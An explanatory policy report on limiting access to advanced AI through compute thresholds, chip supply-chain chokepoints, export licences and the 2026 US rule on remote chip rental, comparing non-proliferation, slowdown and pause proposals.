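# Limiting access to advanced AI: non-proliferation, hardware controls and a pause on development

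## What controls on advanced AI act on

Controls on advanced AI are rules and technical measures through which governments limit who can train or run the most capable AI systems. The best-known example is the export rules that the United States introduced in October 2022, which prohibited the sale of the chips most useful for AI to Chinese organisations and restricted the machines and software used to make those chips. Researchers have proposed going much further, with chips that report their own location, tighter security for finished models and even an international halt to developing anything more capable than what already exists. Any such control has to act on something that AI developers cannot do without.

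### What goes into a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability at a given time. Developers train one by passing a very large amount of text, code and other material through a network of adjustable numbers, correcting the numbers after each batch until the network predicts the material well. They then have it practise on tasks whose results a program or a person can score. The final numbers are the model's weights. Inference, which means running the finished model to answer a request, does not change the weights.

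Training takes computing power, or compute, and nearly all of it comes from AI chips. These are processors built for AI work, such as Nvidia's H100, and companies install them by the thousand in data centres. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, puts the scale of a frontier training run at 10,000 or 100,000 chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the leading system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 chips, cost $7 billion in hardware and drew as much power as 250,000 households.

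Developers also need data, algorithms and people who can make all this work. The data now includes simulated tasks for models to practise on as well as text, and the algorithms are the design of the network and the method for training it. Of these inputs, researchers have best measured the link between compute and capability. Sastry and colleagues (2024) report in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the compute behind notable AI systems grew 350-million-fold in thirteen years, and that basic measures of performance improved smoothly as compute increased.

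Barnett points out that a model trained on tens of thousands of chips can run on a single cluster of a few. Serving millions of customers still takes vast data centres, but running one copy for one owner takes very little computing power. Anyone who steals the weights, or downloads them after the developer publishes them, can therefore run the model without the expense of training it.

### Which inputs a government can get hold of

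How well a government can control an input to advanced AI depends on whether outsiders can see it, count it, withhold it from particular people, and recover it if it ends up where it shouldn't.

| Input | Can outsiders see it? | Can they count it? | Can they withhold it? | Can they take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Yes, in large data centres | Yes, by number and specification | Yes | Sometimes, by seizure or disconnection; hard once chips have scattered |
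| Data | Rarely | By volume, not by worth | Only while it stays private | No |
| Algorithms | Rarely | No | Only while they stay secret | No |
| Skilled people | Partly | Heads, but not ability | Only within narrow legal limits | No |
| Model weights | No | Size yes, copies no | Only until a leak or a release | No |

Chips are a good target for controls because they are physical and because frontier training needs so many of them in one place, with the power lines and cooling to match. *Huawei Horinger*, a profile by the AI hardware research group Epoch AI, shows some of what an outsider can learn. The group used satellite images, the cooling equipment, company disclosures and knowledge of which chips were available to estimate that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had a capacity of 170 megawatts and about 81,000 H100-equivalents. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia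 H100 chip, measured in operations per second.) It helped that Huawei had disclosed some information about the site. Sastry and colleagues note that an owner could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding the building does not reveal which models run there.

Access to chips is simple to withhold in principle, because whoever physically holds a chip decides who may use it, and two customers cannot use it at once. Recovering chips is harder to be sure of. A government can seize them or cut their power, but it has to find them first, and Barnett thinks the wide spread of AI hardware might be irreversible in practice. He judges it considerably easier to track chips as they leave the factory than to trace those already sold.

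Data and algorithms are intangible. A company can keep a training method secret, and many do, but once the method is published, anyone can copy it at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues cite the precedent of RSA, an encryption method that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

Weights are worse in one respect, since they are the finished product and not just instructions for making it. The weights of the top open-weight models, which anyone can download, take up around one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves copies on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages. So even an honest developer that deleted a model could not prove to a rival government that no copy survived, and Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis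 (2025) therefore conclude that authorities might do better to prevent the training of a dangerous model than to track down copies afterwards.

Controls on people are difficult because governments have little right to restrict what researchers think or whom they work with, and because measures of talent, such as citation counts, are poor. However, Barnett observes that relatively few people can meaningfully advance the frontier, and a state might struggle to recruit several of them for a secret programme without being noticed. Secret programmes would become harder to detect this way if AI systems took over much of the research.

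Sastry and colleagues compare compute with uranium, another physical input that governments can track and withhold. The comparison holds for training but not for a finished model, which can run on a small fraction of the chips used to train it, whereas a nuclear weapon has to contain its fissile material. Control over compute is therefore strongest before a model exists.

Control over compute also does little about small specialised systems. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the same work, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can. Its training took fewer than 10^23 FLOP (arithmetic operations on floating-point numbers), about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took. A rule strict enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would also catch many harmless ones. Other drawbacks listed in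 the summary are that monitoring can expose private information and that control over compute can entrench whoever holds it. The summary also includes a warning that several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, an AI developer with an interest in the rules.

### The chip supply chain

All this would matter less if many companies could make AI chips. Very few can, and at some stages there is only one.

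The first stage is lithography, the use of light to print circuit patterns on silicon. According to Tom's Hardware, makers of the most advanced chips rely on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which only the Dutch company ASML supplies. The machines are few enough to list individually. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about Europe's future in AI, assumes there will be around 700 worldwide by 2031.

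Those machines go to fabrication plants, where the dominant company is Taiwan's TSMC, which manufactures chips that other firms design. It took a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4% in the same market data (蘇, 2026, *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*). These shares cover chips of every kind, including those for phones and laptops, and they depend on how the market is defined. Zeng (2026), an analyst at the research firm IDC, uses a broader definition and expects TSMC to have 44% this year. Barnett notes that a small number of plants produce virtually all high-end AI chips, which is the more relevant fact for controls. Most of those chips also need advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory in one unit, and TSMC is a leading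 supplier of that too.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Three companies share the market. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50%, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% for the second quarter of 2026 (rounding takes the sum past 100). None of the three is Chinese, which severely limits Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei in 2026. It expects the gap to narrow to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows, so this chokepoint may be much weaker by then.

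Chip design is less concentrated, but Nvidia still leads by a wide margin. Its chips made up about 65.5% of the AI compute that the main vendors shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi, a publisher of data graphics. Google shipped about a third as much as Nvidia, mostly for its own data centres and cloud customers. AMD, Amazon and Huawei shipped far less, and Huawei's share was roughly 3% of the total.

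### Who owns the world's AI compute

The companies that use the chips are at the far end of the chain. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that vendors had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by then, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running. The stock tripled during 2025, so the absolute numbers are already well out of date, though the shares change more slowly.

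Companies that train frontier models often do not own the chips they use. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs, mainly from the big cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these central estimates of the chips each developer was using at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents: OpenAI 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million. Outsiders can estimate how many chips have been sold far more accurately than they can determine who is using them and for what.

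Those five developers' chips add up to about 6 million, probably under half of the operating total. The rest run recommendation systems, smaller models and much else, but many of them could in principle train a frontier model. Talk of concentration can mislead because a frontier training run takes only a small share of the world's chips. A run on 100,000 H100s, the upper of Barnett's two figures, would use 0.5% of the 20 million. A government could therefore account for 99% of the world's AI chips and still miss enough for a frontier run, if someone managed to gather the missing chips and use them together. Smuggled chips make the gap harder to judge, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves them out of its estimate for China.

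Estimates by country are rougher. Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of AI supercomputer performance and China 15% in March 2025, using a dataset that covered only 10–20% of the world total. More recently, Europe 2031 put China at around 11% of AI compute measured by electrical power, but only about 5% in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips perform less computation per watt. Europe also has about 5%. Ownership and location can also differ, because American companies build many data centres abroad.

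### Non-proliferation, slowdown and pause

Governments can use their hold on these inputs for quite different ends, and public debate often runs them together.

Non-proliferation means preventing a capability from spreading to new actors while allowing those who already have it to keep and develop it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the American chip controls of October 2022 as the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime, and proposes strengthening it with a treaty modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Non-proliferation controls usually target chips, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that they could also cover secret algorithms and valuable training data.

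A slowdown reduces the pace at which the most capable models improve, so it has to apply to the leading developers. Heim and colleagues suggest one speculative method, in which a government buys up a large reserve of compute and adjusts how much of it reaches the market. A pause halts the development of more capable models altogether, including by the leading developers, but it can still let people use existing models. The regime Barnett describes, for example, would forbid training runs above a set amount of compute but allow inference on existing models.

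Suppose a government bans the sale of AI chips to a rival country but lets its own leading company train whatever it likes. This is non-proliferation. Even a very strict ban would not be a pause, because the best model in the world can keep improving as fast as before, though the rival may fall behind. If the government also limited how quickly its own company could scale up, that would be a domestic slowdown. Under a pause, neither the company nor the rival could train anything more capable, and each side would want proof that the other was complying.

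Barnett argues that steering or slowing AI development takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it, because each requires a government to know where the chips are and what they are used for. The politics differ more, because a country that dominates a link in the supply chain can unilaterally deny chips to others, while one that slows only its own development risks being overtaken.

Supporters of these policies also have different harms in mind. Some worry about misuse, because if more people can run a highly capable model, more people could use it to help make a biological weapon or to watch a whole population. Non-proliferation addresses that directly. Others are concerned with military advantage, and Sastry and colleagues describe the chip controls as an attempt to slow the technological progress of geopolitical adversaries, especially in military capability. A pause suits that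 purpose badly, since it would also stop the leading country from extending its lead. Others worry about loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its makers' intentions and nobody can stop it. That system could well be the leading company's next model, and keeping chips from a rival would not prevent that.

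## Choosing what to restrict and where to set the limit

Whichever of these harms a government wants to prevent, it needs a line between what it restricts and what it allows. Risk rises gradually, so there is no natural place to draw that line. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes useful thresholds as pragmatic compromises between what deserves scrutiny and what regulators can measure. The main candidates for a threshold are training compute, chip cluster size, the performance of each chip, capability test results, and the developer's spending or revenue.

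### What a limit can measure

Most people in this debate care mainly about capability. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write that they would prefer to limit it directly. They propose limiting training compute instead, because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligence.

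A developer has to plan its training compute in advance, so a regulator can act before the model exists. A limit on training compute covers large general-purpose models, whoever makes them. It misses small specialised models such as AlphaFold 2, and any capabilities a model gains after training.

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for the EU's AI Act cover the two ways to estimate training compute. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time. The architecture method uses the model's design, and a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter (one of the model's adjustable numbers) for each token (a piece of text) in the training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. An outsider can check one method against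 the other, but usually with numbers from the developer. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), none of the three jurisdictions it covers has an independent technical way to confirm that reported figures are accurate or that developers have disclosed every run.

A limit on cluster size restricts equipment that could be used for a large training run, whatever the owner says the chips are for. Inspectors with access to the building can check compliance by counting the chips. The limit also covers owners who only run finished models for customers. Its main gap is that developers could spread training across several smaller sites. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, warns that recent algorithms could make this practical at frontier scale, and recommends that owners register clusters above a set computing speed or amount of memory.

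Chip performance is the easiest criterion to check, because an official can look up the specification. The usual measure is total processing performance, which multiplies the number of operations a chip performs each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance of 15,824 (989 times 16). At 8 bits it performs about twice as many operations on numbers half as long, so the product barely changes and a manufacturer gains nothing by quoting a different precision. A performance limit covers sales of powerful chips, but it doesn't stop a buyer from collecting a large number of weaker ones or control how anyone uses the chips afterwards.

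Capability tests can identify a small model that is dangerous or a large one that is harmless. But they are a poor trigger for a ban on training, because a model has to exist before it can be tested. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, add that tests for dangerous capabilities cannot account for failures that nobody has anticipated. Testing also requires staff and access to the models. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

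Money is the crudest measure. Spending on a training run roughly follows compute, and auditors know how to check it, but the same sum buys more computing each year, and a company that owns its chips has some freedom in how it reports the cost. A regulator can learn almost nothing about a model from its developer's revenue. Legislators have combined financial thresholds with compute thresholds to spare small firms. A California bill vetoed in 2024 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The state's 2025 law keeps the 10^26 threshold and reserves its heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A well-funded start-up with few customers could train the same model and escape those duties.

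### Limits in law and in draft agreements

Under the EU's AI Act, a model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its developer has to assess and reduce that risk. The rules do not prohibit training above this threshold. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains that the developer can contest the presumption with evidence about the model's capabilities, and that the Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk. According to the European Commission, a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) states that these rules have applied since August 2025 and that the EU has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. An amendment this year postponed other parts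 of the Act but, the National Law Review notes, left the rules for the largest models on schedule.

US President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. It also set a reporting threshold for computing clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second, about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025.

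Scher and colleagues drafted far stricter limits, which no government has adopted, and they acknowledge that the political will for them does not exist. Their draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A developer could start a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP only after giving its code and data to an international body and getting written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The ceiling for further training of models that predate the agreement would be 10^23 FLOP. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents in one place or one network would have to keep them at a declared site, open to monitoring. Scher and colleagues call these numbers best guesses that need further study.

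A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would set the limit below what developers have already reached. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had passed that level by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3. They want the limit low enough to leave a buffer, because better methods will make future models trained with the same compute more capable. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent, since it required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of existing warships.

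Other proposals are far less restrictive. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) reviewed eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* and found that only four give numbers. Two are described above, and the others are *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre. The conversions into H100s below are rounded.

| Proposal | Training run: ban above | Training run: licence or monitoring above | Cluster: ban above | Cluster: licence or monitoring above |
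|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | none | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none | none | none |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second (10,000 H100s) | 10^17 FLOP per second (100 H100s) |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second (100,000 H100s) | 10^18 FLOP per second (1,000 H100s) |

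The compute limits in proposed bans on AI training differ by a factor of a thousand. A ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would permit a training run with about 300 times the compute used for DeepSeek-V3. People who support a cap may therefore have very different policies in mind.

### From chips to FLOP

A limit on clusters and a limit on training runs have to be consistent, which can be checked with simple arithmetic. The compute in a training run is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times utilisation, times the running time. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, which is well under 100% because they spend time waiting for data and for each other.

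Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100s unmonitored. Each H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, so sixteen running at 50% utilisation perform 16 × 10^15 × 0.5, or 8 × 10^15, FLOP per second. At that rate, they would reach 10^22 FLOP in 1.25 million seconds, a little over 14 days, and 10^24 FLOP in about four years.

These times are shorter at lower precision. An H100 works roughly twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, so the same cluster needs about seven days and two years, the figures Scher and colleagues use. This could help a developer finish before an inspector arrives, but it would not get them under the limit on total FLOP, because the draft counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

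| Cluster, at 50% utilisation | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s, 16-bit | 14 days | 4 years | 400 years |
| 16 H100s, 8-bit | 7 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 160 H100s, 16-bit | 35 hours | 145 days | 40 years |
| 160 H100s, 8-bit | 17 hours | 72 days | 20 years |
| 100,000 H100s, 16-bit | 3 minutes | 6 hours | 23 days |

With ten times the chips, a four-year project takes about five months, so the limit of sixteen is effective only if the rules prevent developers from combining clusters. The draft therefore treats chips as a single cluster if they share a site, if the links between their host machines add up to more than 25 gigabits per second, or if they are networked to work on the same job. It also limits total memory to 1,280 gigabytes to make it harder to spread one training run over many small clusters.

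The numbers fit less well for models that already exist. Someone with a downloaded open-weight model and sixteen H100s, worth half a million dollars, could reach the 10^23 ceiling on further training in 145 days, or in 72 days at 8-bit precision. Anything above 10^22 needs approval, so the owner would be breaking the agreement well before that, but the cluster would still be large enough to do the training.

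### Setting the limit low or high

The case for a high limit is that it exempts nearly everyone. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* favours a limit of 10^26 FLOP partly because only a few companies can train at that scale, and they do it only once or twice a year. A regulator could give each run proper attention.

High limits are also easier to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, if nobody is trying to hide them. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container and has no distinctive cooling equipment. At 16-bit precision and 50% utilisation, 10,000 H100s take about 230 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, and 100 take just as long to reach 10^24. An agency enforcing the higher limit can therefore look mostly for large buildings, but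 lowering the limit to 10^24 would mean it also had to find container-sized sites.

A high limit, however, may permit the model it was meant to stop. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and that the harm from setting the limit too high is so great that governments should err towards a lower one. Governments can raise a limit that proves too strict, but may not recover from one that proves too loose. This argument seems right if there is a substantial chance of catastrophe just above the existing frontier. It is much weaker for someone who thinks that chance is remote, or who mainly wants to keep a rival behind.

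A low limit has considerable drawbacks. A university group that ran sixteen H100s for three weeks would cross 10^22 FLOP and need the approval of two governments. It could also use only training methods on an official list, so it could not test new ones at that scale, and testing new methods is a large part of what such groups do. The draft allows exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving vehicles, but officials would have to grant them.

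Similar arguments have already shaped the EU's much milder rules. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) records that the Commission's working paper suggested a threshold of 10^22 FLOP for general-purpose models, which the final guidelines raised to 10^23. France and Germany have also pushed for a higher systemic-risk threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025). Experts also supported a revision, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who is not known for favouring lighter rules. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April 2026 tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months, and the Commission had still not committed to a change. Meanwhile, improving methods make models below any fixed threshold more capable, so a threshold can become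 too high for safety even while it is too low for industry.

### Whether training compute still tracks capability

All these limits on training runs assume that more training compute produces a more capable model. That has held up well across many models over many years. Training compute is a less reliable guide to how capable any particular model is, because developers now get much of their models' performance from steps that add little to the compute total or aren't counted in it.

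Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and training strengthens whatever worked, is one such step. DeepSeek applied it to its V3 model to build R1. Scher and colleagues estimate that V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and R1 about 4 × 10^24. These rounded figures suggest that roughly a third more compute turned an ordinary chatbot into a model far better at mathematics and programming. Both models are below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, although V3 alone was close to the state of the art in August 2025.

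A cumulative total in principle includes reinforcement learning, but a rule has to specify whether to count the operations a model uses to generate its practice attempts, which can be most of the total, or only those that update its weights. The rule also has to cover people who improve someone else's model. In the EU, they take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For a model trained with 10^26 FLOP, a third is over 3 × 10^25, so an outsider could add three times the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP without becoming the provider. The lower ceiling on further training in Scher and colleagues' draft addresses this better, if it can be enforced.

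Distillation trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the new model's compute total can leave out the compute used to train the stronger model. Technology's Legal Edge points out that the EU partly addresses this by counting a smaller variant as a general-purpose model if the larger model it came from was one. This rule is simple to apply when one company makes both models, but harder when the smaller one belongs to a different company, perhaps in another country, that does not admit where its data came from.

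Longer computation at the time of use (inference) is a bigger problem for these limits because it needs no further training. An owner can let a model work on a problem for hours, or run many attempts and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews the existing threshold regimes and finds that none imposes any obligations on inference. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement relies heavily on the link between training compute and capability, and that if a model capable of catastrophic harm already existed, governments would have to control its use as well as further training. Limits on clusters work better here because a cap on chips also caps how many copies of a model someone can run and how fast.

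I think training compute still has some use as a trigger. R1 needed V3 as its base, and V3 took thousands of chips. *Beyond Training* takes a similar view and keeps the thresholds as a first screen for models that deserve a closer look. That is good enough for a reporting rule like the EU's, because testing the model later can correct an error in the first screen. A ban on training has no later stage for correcting errors, so it needs a wider margin.

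To keep that margin, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that regulators run a broad set of capability tests on new models and adjust the compute limit whenever a model reaches a given score with less compute than the previous best. They admit that nobody has settled which tests to use, and that existing tests are imprecise enough to need a substantial safety margin of their own. The EU could instead rely more on its power to designate individual models, whatever their compute. However, the Commission gave the criteria for such designations a lower priority in February 2026, according to an internal document described in Bertuzzi's *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (2026).

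## Controlling who can buy AI chips or rent them remotely

The restrictions that bind AI developers apply before training, when somebody tries to buy the chips, and none of the compute limits now in law stops anyone from training a model. The United States has required licences for sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In November 2026 it extended the requirement to many foreign data centres that rent the chips to Chinese companies.

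### How an export licence works

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which items need a licence and who gets one. Suppose a distributor in Singapore wants to sell 1,000 H100s to a data centre company in Malaysia. The distributor has to check several details of the sale, any one of which can mean it needs a licence.

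The bureau's list of controlled goods has one entry for advanced AI chips, which covers the H100, and another for computers that contain such chips. The distributor isn't American, and TSMC made the chips in Taiwan, but American export law applies to the goods, whoever sells them. The foreign direct product rule extends the law to chips that foreign factories make with American technology or software.

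Whether a sale needs a licence also depends on the destination. Exports to China have needed one since 2022, and exports to Malaysia since November 2026. The distributor must also find out who owns the buyer. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) explains that, since November 2023, sellers have needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The rule applies wherever the chips are going, so a Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing company counts as Chinese.

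The intended use can also trigger a licence requirement, even if the destination and the owner do not. After delivery, the Malaysian company may need its own licence to sell the chips to someone in a third country (a re-export), pass them to another Malaysian owner or put them to a restricted use.

The bureau reviews each application under a published policy. Under a presumption of denial, it refuses unless the applicant gives good reason for an exception. Case-by-case review has no default, so the result depends more on the conditions the bureau sets and on current politics.

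Once the chips have left, the bureau has limited means of checking where they went. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), the researcher Jacob Feldgoise lists its sources as trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and inspections overseas. He sees two main obstacles. Most of the chips are made outside the United States, where American police can't easily act. A chip may also pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and it could be diverted at each sale.

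### The rules from 2022 to early 2026

The US government had been tightening controls on semiconductors since 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. In October 2022 it restricted advanced AI chips as a class. Nvidia then designed weaker chips for Chinese customers, the H800 and later the H20, which stayed just below the thresholds. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites estimates that about a million Nvidia processors reached China legally in 2024, most of them H800s and H20s. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips that year.

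The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the controls in October 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well, but it reversed this in July. China then restricted imports of the H20.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion framework of January 2025 would have set up a much broader, worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) notes that it also covered the weights of closed models, and that most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. Industry and American allies had protested against it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

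Policy towards China then loosened. In December 2025 the administration announced that it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip ever approved for sale there. In January, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. The new policy did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), sellers must certify that American customers have enough supply, send the chips to a third party in the United States for testing, and have safeguards on who buys the chips and who can use them remotely. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced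 AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) reports that the government also raised tariffs on chips in the same performance range.

In the same week, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to bring the remote rental of controlled chips under export law (Wise, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) concludes that the two developments sent mixed signals about what the United States was trying to achieve. That seems fair, since the government had made it easier for Chinese companies to own H200s just as legislators were trying to stop them from renting the same chips.

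### Why renting escaped the rules

Export law developed for goods that cross a border, but a Chinese company that rents H100s in Malaysia never takes possession of a chip. It sends code and data to the data centre over the internet and gets results back. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export rules. The bureau reaffirmed this in 2014. A company could therefore rent chips that it was not allowed to buy, although sanctions and some restrictions on use still applied.

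Renting chips is nearly as good as owning them for training a model. The weights are the valuable product, and a customer can download them when the run is finished.

Chinese companies have made wide use of remote chip rental. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had remote access to around 2,300 leading chips. For China as a whole, ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report that relays the South China Morning Post, puts rented foreign compute at the equivalent of 1 million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. That forecast came out three weeks before the United States changed the rules.

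### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it applies before the public has commented on it. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

Under the first part, a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to any data centre abroad if it knows that the data centre will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau. A company counts as being from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered there. In export law, knowing includes being aware that something is highly probable. According to Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, the embargo list has more than 20 countries, including Iran and North Korea. China matters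 most here. The bureau will review applications case by case.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, added up across all the chips. Each H100 counts for 15,824 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. INF Tech's 2,300 chips would come to about 36 million units, three times the limit, even if they were only H100s.

This limit still allows substantial training. In a little over 100 days, 758 H100s running at 50% utilisation and 16-bit precision could perform as much computation as was used to train DeepSeek-V3. According to Morrison Foerster, the limit applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones that share resources and balance work between them. A company that rented just under the limit at several unconnected sites might therefore escape the requirement, though using them all for one training run would be harder.

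The rule covers changes of use as well as new sales. An owner that bought chips for local customers and later starts renting a significant volume to a Chinese company needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export. Owners whose data centres were already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. Owners also can't rely on the usual exemption for foreign-made equipment with little American content.

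Recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social media, are exempt because the bureau does not think they pose the same threat to national security. The exemption spares a lot of ordinary business, but it will be difficult to police because the same chips can run recommendation systems and train models.

The second part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because the bureau sees a higher than normal risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. Buyers with an American headquarters or ultimate parent are exempt if the supplier files reports. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says these reports are due monthly. A large American cloud company can therefore expand in Malaysia without waiting for a licence, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply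 for one. Both are subject to the data centre requirement if they serve Chinese customers.

The rule also tightens controls on chips that Chinese companies design and have others make. Factories and packaging firms already had to presume that an advanced chip was a controlled AI chip unless they could show otherwise. The rule gives them fewer ways to do so when the designer comes from a country subject to licence requirements. It also formally repeals the AI Diffusion framework.

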